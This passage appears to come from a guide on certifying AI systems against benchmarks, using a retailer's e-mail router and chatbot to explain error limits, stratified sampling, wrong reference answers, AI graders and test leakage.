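A cost-weighted score works well for choosing between products, but separate limits seem better for a certificate, because a weighted score lets a provider make up for mislaid danger reports by routing more billing questions correctly. Readers of the certificate can also understand a limit like "at most 2 percent of danger reports mislaid" without knowing anyone's cost estimates. Separate limits require a larger test, since the tester needs enough cases of each kind.

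An overall error rate can hide poor results in one language, just as it hid the plant app's poor results on poisonous look-alikes. If nine tenths of the mail is German and the rest English, and the router misroutes 3 percent of German and 13 percent of English messages, its overall error rate is 4 percent and it passes. A further limit of, say, 8 percent for each language would catch this. Wiesbrock gives the more serious example of a train that may fail to detect at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. A system that misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people could still average about that rate. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit has to hold for each group separately. The parties should name the groups before the test, because anyone who searches the results long enough will find some group that scored badly by chance.

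### Setting the pass mark

The retailer's 5 percent still lacks a justification. Neither *Recital 74* nor *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed attempt so far to turn the Act into checks, supplies one. The paper sorts the legal duties into 11 categories and assigns document checks and tests to each. It leaves "appropriate accuracy" to be interpreted for each use and its risks, and sets no numerical limits. Its only test for accuracy and uncertainty is calibration, which checks whether a model's stated confidence matches its performance. A router that is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent confidence would score perfectly on this test. The paper also requires evidence of performance that assessors can trace back to the requirements and risks, so someone must already have set the number.

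Schnurr proposes as a general rule that an AI system should be at least as accurate as the average human at the task or, if a conventional technical system in common use does better, at least as accurate as that system. If the retailer's clerks misroute 6 percent of messages and its old keyword filter misroutes 9 percent, the new router may misroute at most 6 percent. Schnurr considers requiring AI to outperform these alternatives because it brings extra risks, such as opacity, but thinks that risks and benefits are too different in kind to offset against each other.

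Where other AI systems already do the task, the comparison also includes them, but only at a level of accuracy that has been established for a reasonable period and is not exceptional. If several routers have had an error rate of 3 percent for years, a limit of 6 percent is no longer appropriate, but a single product that reached 1 percent last month does not yet change the limit. Schnurr wants to protect companies that have invested in older systems and give competitors time to catch up. (CERRE's project had support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, though the paper states that the views are the author's own.) A less accurate system could still be acceptable if its provider proves that it offers important benefits the alternatives lack.

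The rule is practical because the retailer can measure its clerks on the same messages. But it has to compare each kind of error separately, because clerks who are careless with billing questions may rarely miss a report of a burning charger. The comparison also shows only what is achievable. If the clerks lose one danger report in five, a router that does the same is no worse, but customers are still at risk.

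Nessler and colleagues start from the harm instead. In ordinary engineering, they argue, a risk analysis treats the likelihood of a failure as given. With a trained model, the likelihood becomes a variable for which someone sets a target, and that target is the minimum performance. For the retailer's danger reports, the calculation could be:

highest tolerable miss rate = H / (M × π × q)

H is the number of harmful delays per month that the retailer will tolerate, M is the number of messages per month, and q is the chance that a mislaid report leads to a harmful delay. If M is 50,000 and 1 percent of messages are danger reports, the retailer receives 500 danger reports a month. If other departments forward nine out of ten mislaid reports the same day, q is 0.1. A retailer that tolerates one harmful delay a month (H = 1) can then accept 10 mislaid reports, or 2 percent of the 500. Router B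 mislays 5 percent, so it fails, although it compared well with router A.

For ordinary messages, a 5 percent limit allows up to 2,500 misrouted e-mails a month. Forwarding that many at two minutes each takes about 83 hours, and the retailer can decide whether it is willing to pay for that.

The value of H does not come from this arithmetic. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compare the acceptable failure rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. They want a competent authority, rather than the developer, to fix the rate publicly before the test so that affected people can contest it. They do not say how the authority should reach its decision. They also propose dividing the total into a budget that gives each operating condition its own failure rate, weighted by how often the condition occurs.

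Their case study, an emergency braking system for cars, also shows how easily units can be confused. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure per billion operating hours, then compare it with the probability that the system misreads an altered image. Comparing an hourly rate with a rate per image requires knowing how many images the system processes in an hour and how often a misreading causes a braking failure.

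No authority will set limits for an e-mail router, so the retailer has to. The retailer pays for the forwarding and answers to its customers, though the owner of the overheating charger has no say in the limits. The provider can propose a number, but if it does so after seeing its own test results, the number only describes the product. A certifier can refuse to certify against a limit it considers too lax, but it should be wary of setting one for a client who pays for the certificate.

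The finished requirement might be that the router misroutes at most 5 percent of all messages the procedure yields, at most 8 percent of those in either language, and at most 2 percent of danger reports. These limits apply to the router's true error rates. The number of errors allowed in a test sample is a separate statistical question.

### Answers in free text

A customer-service chatbot can answer a question correctly in countless wordings, so nobody can list all the correct outputs. It may also run on a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) requires a defined task and defined permitted inputs before any such application can be assessed. The certifier therefore tests how well the retailer's chatbot answers questions about orders and returns, and does not test the underlying model's other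 abilities.

*Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) defines reliability in a way that fits this case. An evaluation domain consists of a set of questions, a probability distribution over them, and a scoring function that assigns 1 or 0 to each pair of question and answer. Reliability is the probability that a randomly drawn question gets an answer that scores 1. This probability depends on both which question is drawn and how the chatbot answers it, since the chatbot may answer the same question differently on another day. A tester who asks each question five times and scores the best answer is instead measuring the probability that at least one of five answers scores 1.

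The scoring function is where a rubric comes in, a written list of conditions for an acceptable answer. The retailer might require that

- every deadline, price and condition agrees with its current terms,
- the chatbot promises no refund or discount that the terms do not provide for,
- it answers the question or passes it to a member of staff,
- it writes in the customer's language.

An answer should score 1 only if it meets all four conditions. Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a mattress, and the chatbot replies politely and fluently that she has 60 days when the terms say 30. If each condition earned one point, this answer would score three out of four, even though the customer would lose her money. As with the router, the retailer also needs to cap how many questions the chatbot may pass to staff.

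Where people don't know the right answer or have no accepted way to measure accuracy, Schnurr instead requires the system to be accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its users, which someone would have to judge case by case. As stated, no test can show that a system fails this requirement. A rubric could make it testable by listing the answers that would put a user at risk, such as telling a customer to keep using a charger that smells of burning.

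Conversations are harder to specify than single answers. Nessler and colleagues think that typical first prompts could form a certifiable domain, since testers can sample them and score the responses. In later turns the customer reacts to the chatbot's replies, so two chatbots given the same first prompt soon face different ones. Users also rephrase their requests until they get what they want, which Nessler and colleagues regard as a form of attack, even when the user means no harm. A random sample of typical prompts does not predict how a chatbot will handle such rephrasing. A certificate for first prompts therefore doesn't cover a customer who is refused a refund and replies that someone on the phone had already promised it.

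## What makes a benchmark meaningful for an audit

The retailer now has limits for its e-mail router, and a tester needs e-mails to check whether the router meets them. Downloading an existing collection would be quickest, but its e-mails must resemble those the retailer receives. One of the few large collections of real mail is the Enron corpus, which became public during legal investigations into the American energy company. It covers only about 150 employees, according to *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025), and most messages come from a few senior executives and managers. It does not contain the requests a German online shop receives, such as a customer asking to return a lamp. Even if someone assigned every message to one of the retailer's departments, the retailer would learn almost nothing from a router's score on them.

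A benchmark score supports a statement about the product in use only if several conditions hold. The test has to measure the property that the requirement names. Its cases have to cover the application domain and include enough examples of every group that has its own limit, and the tester has to present them to the product in the same form as real cases. The reference answers, which the tester treats as correct, have to be reliable. The scoring rule has to be justified, and the test has to be one that a bad product can fail. If any one of these conditions is not met, the score can be worthless.

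### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where testers want to measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly.

Scores on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, can confuse bias with poor reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) quotes an item in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct option is "not answerable", because the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons poorly, and the accuracy score counts both as the same error.

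Desai and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, was closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). If BBQ accuracy measured bias, its ranking should have been closer to those from the other bias benchmarks.

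BBQ accuracy may still be related to bias. General ability may drive scores on most benchmarks, and the other bias benchmarks often agreed poorly with one another, so they are an unreliable standard for comparison. But a developer could raise a model's BBQ accuracy just by improving its reasoning, and a certificate for low bias would then be unjustified. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

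An auditor assessing one product will rarely have 53 models to compare. An easier check is to show 50 random benchmark items to people who know the job and ask whether a product could fail an item despite having the property being tested, or pass it without having that property.

If the requirement is narrow, the gap between what the benchmark tests and what the product must do is much smaller. For an e-mail router, the job and the test task are nearly the same: sending e-mails to the right department. If the certificate instead promised "better customer service", someone would have to show that correct routing leads to it.

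### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword. A language model then screened out irrelevant papers, leaving 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Some of the results:

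| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Draws at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match with a reference answer | 81.3% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The experts also judged 47.8 percent of the definitions to be contested. These percentages are rough because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

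For an audit, the most worrying figure is the 17.1 percent. Extending an error rate from a benchmark's items to a whole domain requires knowing how the items were chosen, and many builders used whatever was at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how the model performs with larger numbers.

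A second review comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, collected about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that mainly discuss the shortcomings of benchmarks. They began with well-cited papers and followed the references and citations. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups:

- poor data collection, labelling and documentation
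- weak construct validity
- neglect of the social and cultural context
- a narrow range of tasks, languages and media
- commercial and competitive pressure
- gaming of results
- benchmarks that become standard through citations, whatever their merits
- benchmarks that are too old or too easy for current models
- risks that nobody knows to test for

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are not currently suited to being the only, or even the main, source of the assurances policymakers want. Since they collected only critical studies, their review can't show how common each problem is. Some of the criticisms concern famous public benchmarks and matter less for a private test of one router, but those about data and documentation apply to any test. Of the 24 language-model benchmarks examined in one of the reviewed studies, only four came with scripts for replicating the results.

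*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that automatic checks found major flaws in 25.7 percent of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share was 13.2 percent in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, and 42.2 percent in safety and alignment.

### Drawing the test cases

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from TÜV Austria and its research partners, defines a representative test set as one whose cases testers drew independently and at random, following the written description of the application domain. Readers may interpret that description slightly differently, so the white paper uses the interpretation of an average informed user, an idea borrowed from product liability law.

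An auditor should therefore look more at how testers drew the cases than at whether the resulting set looks varied. One way to check is to give the description to someone who did not build the test, ask them for another 200 e-mails, and compare the mix of languages, departments and months in the two sets.

RVL-CDIP, a standard benchmark for sorting documents by type, shows how poor coverage can make scores misleading. It contains 400,000 scanned pages from litigation against American tobacco companies, dating from roughly the 1950s to 2006. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) took models trained on this benchmark and tested them on documents from other sources. Models that use only the page image lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy, while models that read the text lost 3 to 4. A company that wants to sort this year's invoices could not have predicted these losses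 from the benchmark scores.

#### Random and stratified samples

A simple random sample, in which every e-mail has the same chance of selection, contains few rare cases. Of 2,000 random e-mails to the retailer, only about 20 would report a dangerous product. A router that misroutes 2 percent of such reports would on average misroute 0.4 of these 20, so the test could hardly show whether the router meets the 2 percent limit.

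Stratified sampling divides the domain into groups and draws a random sample from each, so a high overall score is less likely to hide failures in a small group. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a scratch detector in a factory where 80 percent of parts are blue and the rest red. If the detector is 80 percent accurate on a simple random sample, it may be wrong about every red part. The same accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of both colours means it is right about at least 60 percent of the red ones.

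Nessler and colleagues also allow testers to draw critical cases more often than they occur, as long as the testers adjust the performance measure and can justify the adjustment mathematically. For an error rate, the adjustment is the same weighting by share as in the example of cats and dogs:

error rate in the domain = sum over all groups of (share of the domain × error rate in the group)

Suppose the retailer receives 600,000 e-mails a year and tests the router on 1,000 danger reports and 1,000 other messages:

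| | Danger reports | Other messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received in a year | 6,000 | 594,000 | 600,000 |
| In the test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Misrouted in the test | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Error rate in the test | 1% | 6% | 3.5% |
| Real messages per test message | 6 | 594 | |

Danger reports make up half of the test but only 1 percent of the mail. Weighted to match the mail, the router's error rate is 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 6%, or 5.95 percent, which is over the 5 percent limit. A careless tester would skip the weighting, report 3.5 percent, and pass the router.

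Reweighting requires the tester to know which group a message belongs to before drawing it. The retailer can look up which messages ended up with product safety, but its staff may have overlooked some danger reports. If one of the 60 misrouted "other" messages turns out to be such a report, it represents 594 real messages. The estimated number of mislaid danger reports then rises from 60 to 654, and the miss rate from 1 percent to 9.9 percent.

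A figure that depends on one e-mail deserves little trust, but the tester can't ignore it. A better test would have a third group for messages that mention heat, smoke or injury but went to another department, and would sample that group heavily too.

#### Deliberately difficult cases

Testers can also choose cases they expect to cause trouble, such as a message in which a customer jokes that the new kettle "doubles as a firework". These cases help find weaknesses, and a requirement can set a separate limit for them. But if testers pick them by hand, each message's chance of selection is unknown, so the score can't be weighted to give an error rate for the domain. Difficult cases should therefore stay separate from the random sample. The SpamAssassin corpus, an old collection for testing spam filters, separates easy and hard legitimate mail in this way, according to *AURA* (2026), a paper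 on detecting e-mail threats.

Some benchmark builders define difficult cases as those that existing models get wrong. This method also selects cases with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have since relabelled twice. All 66 classifiers in the main group got the same 1,892 images wrong. According to one relabelling, 61 percent of these had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of the whole set. According to the other, 69 percent of them did.

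Only 11 percent were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model recognises, the kind a builder hopes to find. Human selection after the filtering seems to help. People picked out the clear images for ImageNet-A, a difficult set of this kind, and an annotator who checked a sample for Guo found wrong labels in about 10 percent, no more than in the original collection.

### Realistic inputs

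Researchers often clean their data, sometimes for good reasons. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, a study of writing style, started with 600 messages from one Enron employee's sent folder. The researchers removed headers and quoted text, discarded messages that only forwarded something, and kept 369. A tester who cleaned the retailer's mail this way would not learn how the router handles a one-line reply above four pages of quoted text.

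The software around the model also affects measured accuracy. RVL-CDIP contains only images, so anyone testing a text-based model on it has to choose a text-recognition program. Larson and Leach changed only this program, keeping the model architecture the same, and accuracy shifted by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. By comparison, successive generations of LayoutLM, a widely used document model, differ by less than one point. An auditor can check whether the surrounding software gives the router different input in the test than in real use by sending a few sample e-mails through the retailer's mail system and comparing what reaches the router in each case.

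Mixing collections causes a similar problem. *PhishSigma++* (2026), a paper on malicious e-mail, uses 29,142 messages, exactly half of them malicious. Most of the legitimate ones come from Enron and most of the malicious ones from two phishing collections, so a detector could do well by learning accidental differences between the collections. The even split is also unlike most inboxes. Reweighting can correct the split, but not the differences between Enron's mail and other people's.

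### Wrong reference answers

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. If 3 percent of the reference answers in the router's test were wrong, even a perfect router would appear to misroute 3 percent of messages.

If e is the router's true error rate, r the share of wrong reference answers and m the error rate that the tester measures, then

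|e − r| ≤ m ≤ e + r

The measured error rate of a router with a true error rate of 5 percent could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent. Adding more e-mails to the test would not narrow this range.

The result's position in the range depends on whether the router makes the same mistakes as the people who supplied the reference answers. If its errors are unrelated to theirs, nearly all of the 3 percent is added to its measured error rate. The router then needs a true error rate of about 2 percent to measure 5 percent, so the tester has unintentionally made the limit much stricter.

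But developers may have trained the router on the same clerks' decisions that supply the reference answers. The router then learns the clerks' mistakes, and the test counts them as correct. Larson and Leach corrected the labels of 1,166 test pages and found that LayoutLMv3, a model trained on the original labels, gave the old, wrong label for 75.8 percent of them and the corrected one for only 15.7 percent. If the router repeated three quarters of the wrong reference answers and got the rest right, a measured error rate of 5 percent would mean a true rate of 6.5 percent, and the router would pass a test that it should fail.

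Finding a benchmark's wrong answers takes work. Larson and Leach had seven student volunteers inspect all 400,000 pages over about two years. They found that 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong or did not fit a single category. The rate was 9.5 percent for e-mails and 31.3 percent for letters. The best published error rate is 1.2 percent, which a model can reach only by agreeing with many of the faulty labels. Programs that flag suspicious labels would not have been enough, because they rely on a model trained on the same labels.

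A small audit takes much less effort, but the tester should recheck a random sample of the messages marked correct as well as those marked as errors. Rechecking only the errors removes the mistakes that count against the router and leaves the ones that count in its favour.

### When annotators disagree

Annotators, the people who write the reference answers, sometimes disagree. Testers usually have at least two of them label the same cases, and often report their agreement as Cohen's kappa:

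κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Chance agreement is high when a category is rare. Suppose two clerks each mark 100 of 10,000 e-mails as danger reports, with only 50 in common. They agree on 99 percent of the e-mails, but they would agree on about 98 percent by chance, so kappa is only about 0.5. Each clerk has left out half of the e-mails the other marked. Nobody can check a 2 percent limit on mislaid danger reports against reference answers like these.

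Disagreement often means that a rule is missing. The creators of RVL-CDIP never published definitions of its categories, and of the documents that Larson and Leach moved out of the "letter" category, 84 percent were memos. The retailer could prevent much of this disagreement by writing down rules before labeling starts, such as whether "the charger gets quite warm" counts as a danger report.

Some messages will remain ambiguous. Removing them would make the test easier than real use, where the router will still receive such messages. It is better to accept either department as correct and state how many messages this affects.

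### The scoring rule

A scoring rule can count an answer as wrong even though the product did its job. If a router returns "Returns department" and the reference answer is "returns", exact matching marks it as an error. Such details can also affect rankings. When Desai and colleagues compared their scores with those of an earlier project, the rankings mostly agreed on ten shared benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.74. On four others, where models answer freely but have to match a label exactly, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because the two projects prompted the models differently and got answers in different formats.

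Strict matching can still be right. If the retailer's mail system accepts only the exact word "returns", the test should count any other answer as an error, because that answer would leave the message stuck. An auditor can read 50 randomly chosen outputs that the test marked right and 50 that it marked wrong, and check whether the requirement supports each verdict.

### AI models as graders

Grading a chatbot's answers means applying a rubric, and testers often use a language model for this because it is much cheaper than a person. On clear questions, these models can agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, an AI grader agreed with human annotators 86.7 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9 percent of the time. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a memory benchmark, an AI model graded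 92.67 percent of 300 answers correctly.

That may be good enough for comparing chatbots, but not for an auditor with a 5 percent error limit, because this grader is wrong about more than 7 percent of answers. Its errors alone could push a perfect chatbot over the limit or hide most of a bad chatbot's mistakes.

An average can also hide where a grader fails. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how chatbots react when users disagree with them. On one question with four possible labels, the AI grader agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.52 and 0.54). But on responses where the two people agreed, the AI gave their label only 44.9 percent of the time. With the four labels merged into two, this rose to 85.2 percent. A pass-or-fail rubric may therefore suit AI graders better than a finer scale.

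In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), AI graders judged whether two database entries describe the same thing. Their overall correlation with human judgments was 0.86 to 0.92, but it was only 0.23 to 0.41 for matching pairs when the prompt revealed the expected answer. An auditor testing a chatbot should likewise check how well AI graders agree with people separately for acceptable and unacceptable answers, because acceptable answers will usually dominate the average.

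#### Agreement with whom?

Agreement between two AI graders is weak evidence that their grades are correct. The two in *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research integrity, agreed on 96.3 percent of 20,548 cases, but they could be making the same mistakes, so it is good that three people also labeled 1,000 responses. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, found that AI graders agreed with each other far more than human annotators did on how comprehensive an answer was. Yet each grader's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The annotators hardly agreed among themselves on this scale, so their average was a poor standard too, and I would not attribute the weak correlation entirely to the graders.

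Which people a grader agrees with also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI grader with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The grader's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. A grader for the retailer's chatbot should be compared with staff who know the returns policy.

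Some AI graders are stricter than people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one AI grader rejected 12 of 102 claims that the human annotator considered supported. Such a bias may not change a ranking much, but it can determine whether a product passes.

#### Checking and correcting a grader

The Alternative Annotator Test formally checks whether an AI can replace one member of a group of annotators. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a paper on the internals of language models, uses it with three people and 50 items per task. Its AI graders passed, but the test allows the AI to fall short of a person by a set margin, here 0.15. That margin is far too generous for a 5 percent limit, though it may be sensible when human annotators are expensive.

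A more useful approach is to have people regrade a random sample and correct the result:

corrected error rate = AI's rate on all answers + (people's rate − AI's rate on the regraded answers)

Suppose an AI marks 8 percent of 2,000 chatbot answers as unacceptable. On 400 answers that people also graded, the AI marks 8 percent as unacceptable and people mark 5 percent, so the corrected rate is 5 percent. The AI's grades make this result somewhat more precise, but the human grades limit how precise it can be.

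### Room to fail

A benchmark is useless for an audit if every product passes it, even the bad ones. A related problem is saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models score close to the highest level yet reached and too close together to tell apart reliably. The paper found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks, but the exact count depends on how noise is estimated. Under another plausible setting, more than three quarters of the benchmarks moved to a different one of the paper's five saturation levels, although their ranking by saturation changed little.

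Saturation matters less in an audit because an audit doesn't have to rank products. The auditor needs a test that separates products just below the limit from those just above it. A simple way to check the test is to include products that should fail. The retailer's old keyword filter misroutes 9 percent of messages, so if it passes, the test is too easy or the scoring is broken. An experienced employee who takes time over each message should pass. If they don't, the reference answers are probably wrong.

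### A benchmark for the e-mail router

Public e-mail collections fail several of these conditions. Besides Enron, the sources in *AURA* include spam-filter test sets from 2006 and 2008 and a synthetic set of 50,000 spam and 50,000 legitimate messages. Their labels separate spam from legitimate mail, but the retailer wants to know which department should get a message.

So the retailer has to test the router on its own mail. The tester draws from a full year and samples danger reports and English messages more heavily, because each has its own error limit. The clerks' original decisions can't serve as reference answers, because the clerks misroute 6 percent of messages, more than the router is allowed. The department that finally dealt with a message is a better starting point. Two experienced employees then label each test message without seeing the router's answer or each other's, and a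 third settles disagreements.

Customers' e-mails also contain names, addresses and account numbers. The retailer could replace these with plausible fakes, because blacking them out would make the messages unrealistic. Larson and Leach replaced such details this way, and in a check on 445 CVs, the replacements changed none of one classifier's predictions. To check that the same holds for the router, the retailer could run it on both versions of a small sample of e-mails, inside its own systems.

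### A checklist for auditors

An auditor can use the following checks on a finished benchmark. A tester who has kept the product's outputs can correct wrong weights, reference answers or scoring rules without running the product again. Missing or unrealistic cases require a new test.

| Condition | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Ask people who know the job whether failing each of 50 random cases would breach the requirement | The certificate names a broad quality, such as fairness, that the cases test only indirectly |
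| Coverage | Have an outsider draw a second sample from the written description and compare the mix | Nobody can explain how the cases got into the test |
| Weighting | Recalculate the overall error rate with each group's real share | The overall rate is a plain average over a stratified or hand-picked set |
| Subgroups | Count the cases in every group with its own limit | A product exactly at the limit would make less than one error in the group |
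| Input conditions | Compare what reaches the product in the test and in use | Testers cleaned, shortened or converted the inputs |
| Reference answers | Have two people relabel a random sample without seeing the old answers or the product's outputs | The share of wrong answers is close to the permitted error rate |
| Annotator agreement | Ask for kappa in each important category and the written rules for unclear cases | The only figure is overall percentage agreement |
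| Scoring rule | Read random outputs that the test marked right and wrong | Good answers fail because of their format |
| AI graders | Have qualified people regrade random answers, and compare good and bad answers separately | The only evidence is agreement with another AI |
| Room to fail | Run one product that should pass and one that should fail | Both get the same verdict |

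## Keeping the test secret and tied to the product on sale

Even if an auditor finds nothing wrong on that checklist, the test result is worthless if the router's developers have seen the test e-mails. No objection to certification by benchmark is more serious than the one Nessler and colleagues raise about this problem. They argue that nobody could ever rule out such exposure when a fixed test set decides who gets a certificate, and they call certifying AI with such sets a fallacy.

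### The case against fixed test sets

Random sampling works only if no information about the test cases has reached the developers or the training process. Suppose a certifier tests every router on the same 2,000 e-mails for years. A pass is worth money, so providers have a reason to find out what is in the test, and each new audit gives them another opportunity. Nobody can prove afterwards that no information leaked, so the score is not fully trustworthy.

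*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions can get into the training data. Developers may collect the test files when they scrape the web, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. They may also train on practice questions that resemble the test, or include the test on purpose. Paraphrases and translations of the questions can also leak, and a search for exact copies won't find them.

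A provider can also learn about the test from its scores. If it submits 30 versions of its router and keeps the one that scores highest, it has used the test to choose its product, even if nobody there has read a test e-mail.

A fairly small leak can be enough. If e is the product's true error rate, c is the share of test cases that leaked, and the product gets all of those right, then

measured error rate = (1 − c) × e

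This assumes that the leaked cases are as difficult as the rest. A router that misroutes 6 percent of e-mails would meet a 5 percent limit after a sixth of the test had leaked, while one that misroutes 10 percent would meet it only after half had leaked. So leakage most helps products that would narrowly fail.

The objection shows that leakage is always possible, but not that it is always large. Researchers have measured its effect, with mixed results.

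### How much leakage inflates scores

By 2019, researchers had been competing on the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost ten years, often adjusting their models after seeing the test results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

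This doesn't seem to be the result of overfitting, where developers tune their models to the particular images in the old tests. If it were, the later, more accurate models should have gained less on the new tests than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

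Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. Crowdworkers had judged whether each image matched its label. When the researchers picked the images that the most workers had accepted, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test instead of 12 points lower.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found how harder images had got into the new test set. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old and new images by the share of workers who accepted them. With only about ten workers per image, that share depended partly on luck. The new candidates were probably worse on average than the images in ImageNet, so their high shares were more often due to luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the workers accepted the old images 85.2 percent of the time and the new ones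 80.7 percent. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

Ten years of public use therefore did little damage to ImageNet as a way of ranking models. An audit, however, depends on the score itself, and Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could have inflated every model's score by about the same number of points. That would leave the ranking unchanged, but an error of 3.6 points would use up most of the router's 5 percent limit.

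#### Tests on the web

Language models learn from text collected from the web, which may include the tests used to evaluate them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for this by having people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of the public test GSM8k. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected by chance. They also solved about as many new problems as old ones in 15 minutes, so if a model scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, harder problems were unlikely to be the reason.

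Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k tended to lose more points, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The best models of the time lost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test.

Since then, leaks have also turned up in leading models. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real, publicly available software, which many model developers also use as training data. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for certain tasks. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it was in a model's training data.

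*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) found complete test questions and answers in the output of some base models, the general models that other developers build on. Across 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked examples lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. That penalty may be too harsh, since a model might have solved some of these questions without seeing them first. Still, a small provider could build a router on such a model without knowing that the test had leaked into it.

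#### Picking the best score

Even a test with new questions every day can favour providers that test many versions of a model. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4, and that providers did not have to publish every score.

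To see what this is worth, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 once and 1069 the other time, with four other models in between. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.)

Arena replied in *Our response* that the difference is within the expected statistical noise. It is, but a provider that is allowed to publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues found gains of 50 to 100 points in their simulations, but Arena objects that this result depends on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

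An audit has no later votes to correct a lucky result. Suppose a router that ought to fail has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If its provider can try k times, each time on a new sample, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95^k

With ten attempts, that is 40 percent. A certifier should therefore limit the number of attempts and state on the certificate how many were made.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on conversations from the Arena. As the share of these conversations in the training data rose from 0 to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The training had limited benefits for other tasks. A retailer would have no reason to object to similar training on its own past mail, because the router's only task is to sort such mail. The training would leak the test only if the data included the test e-mails or near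 copies of them.

### Hidden, rotating and fresh tests

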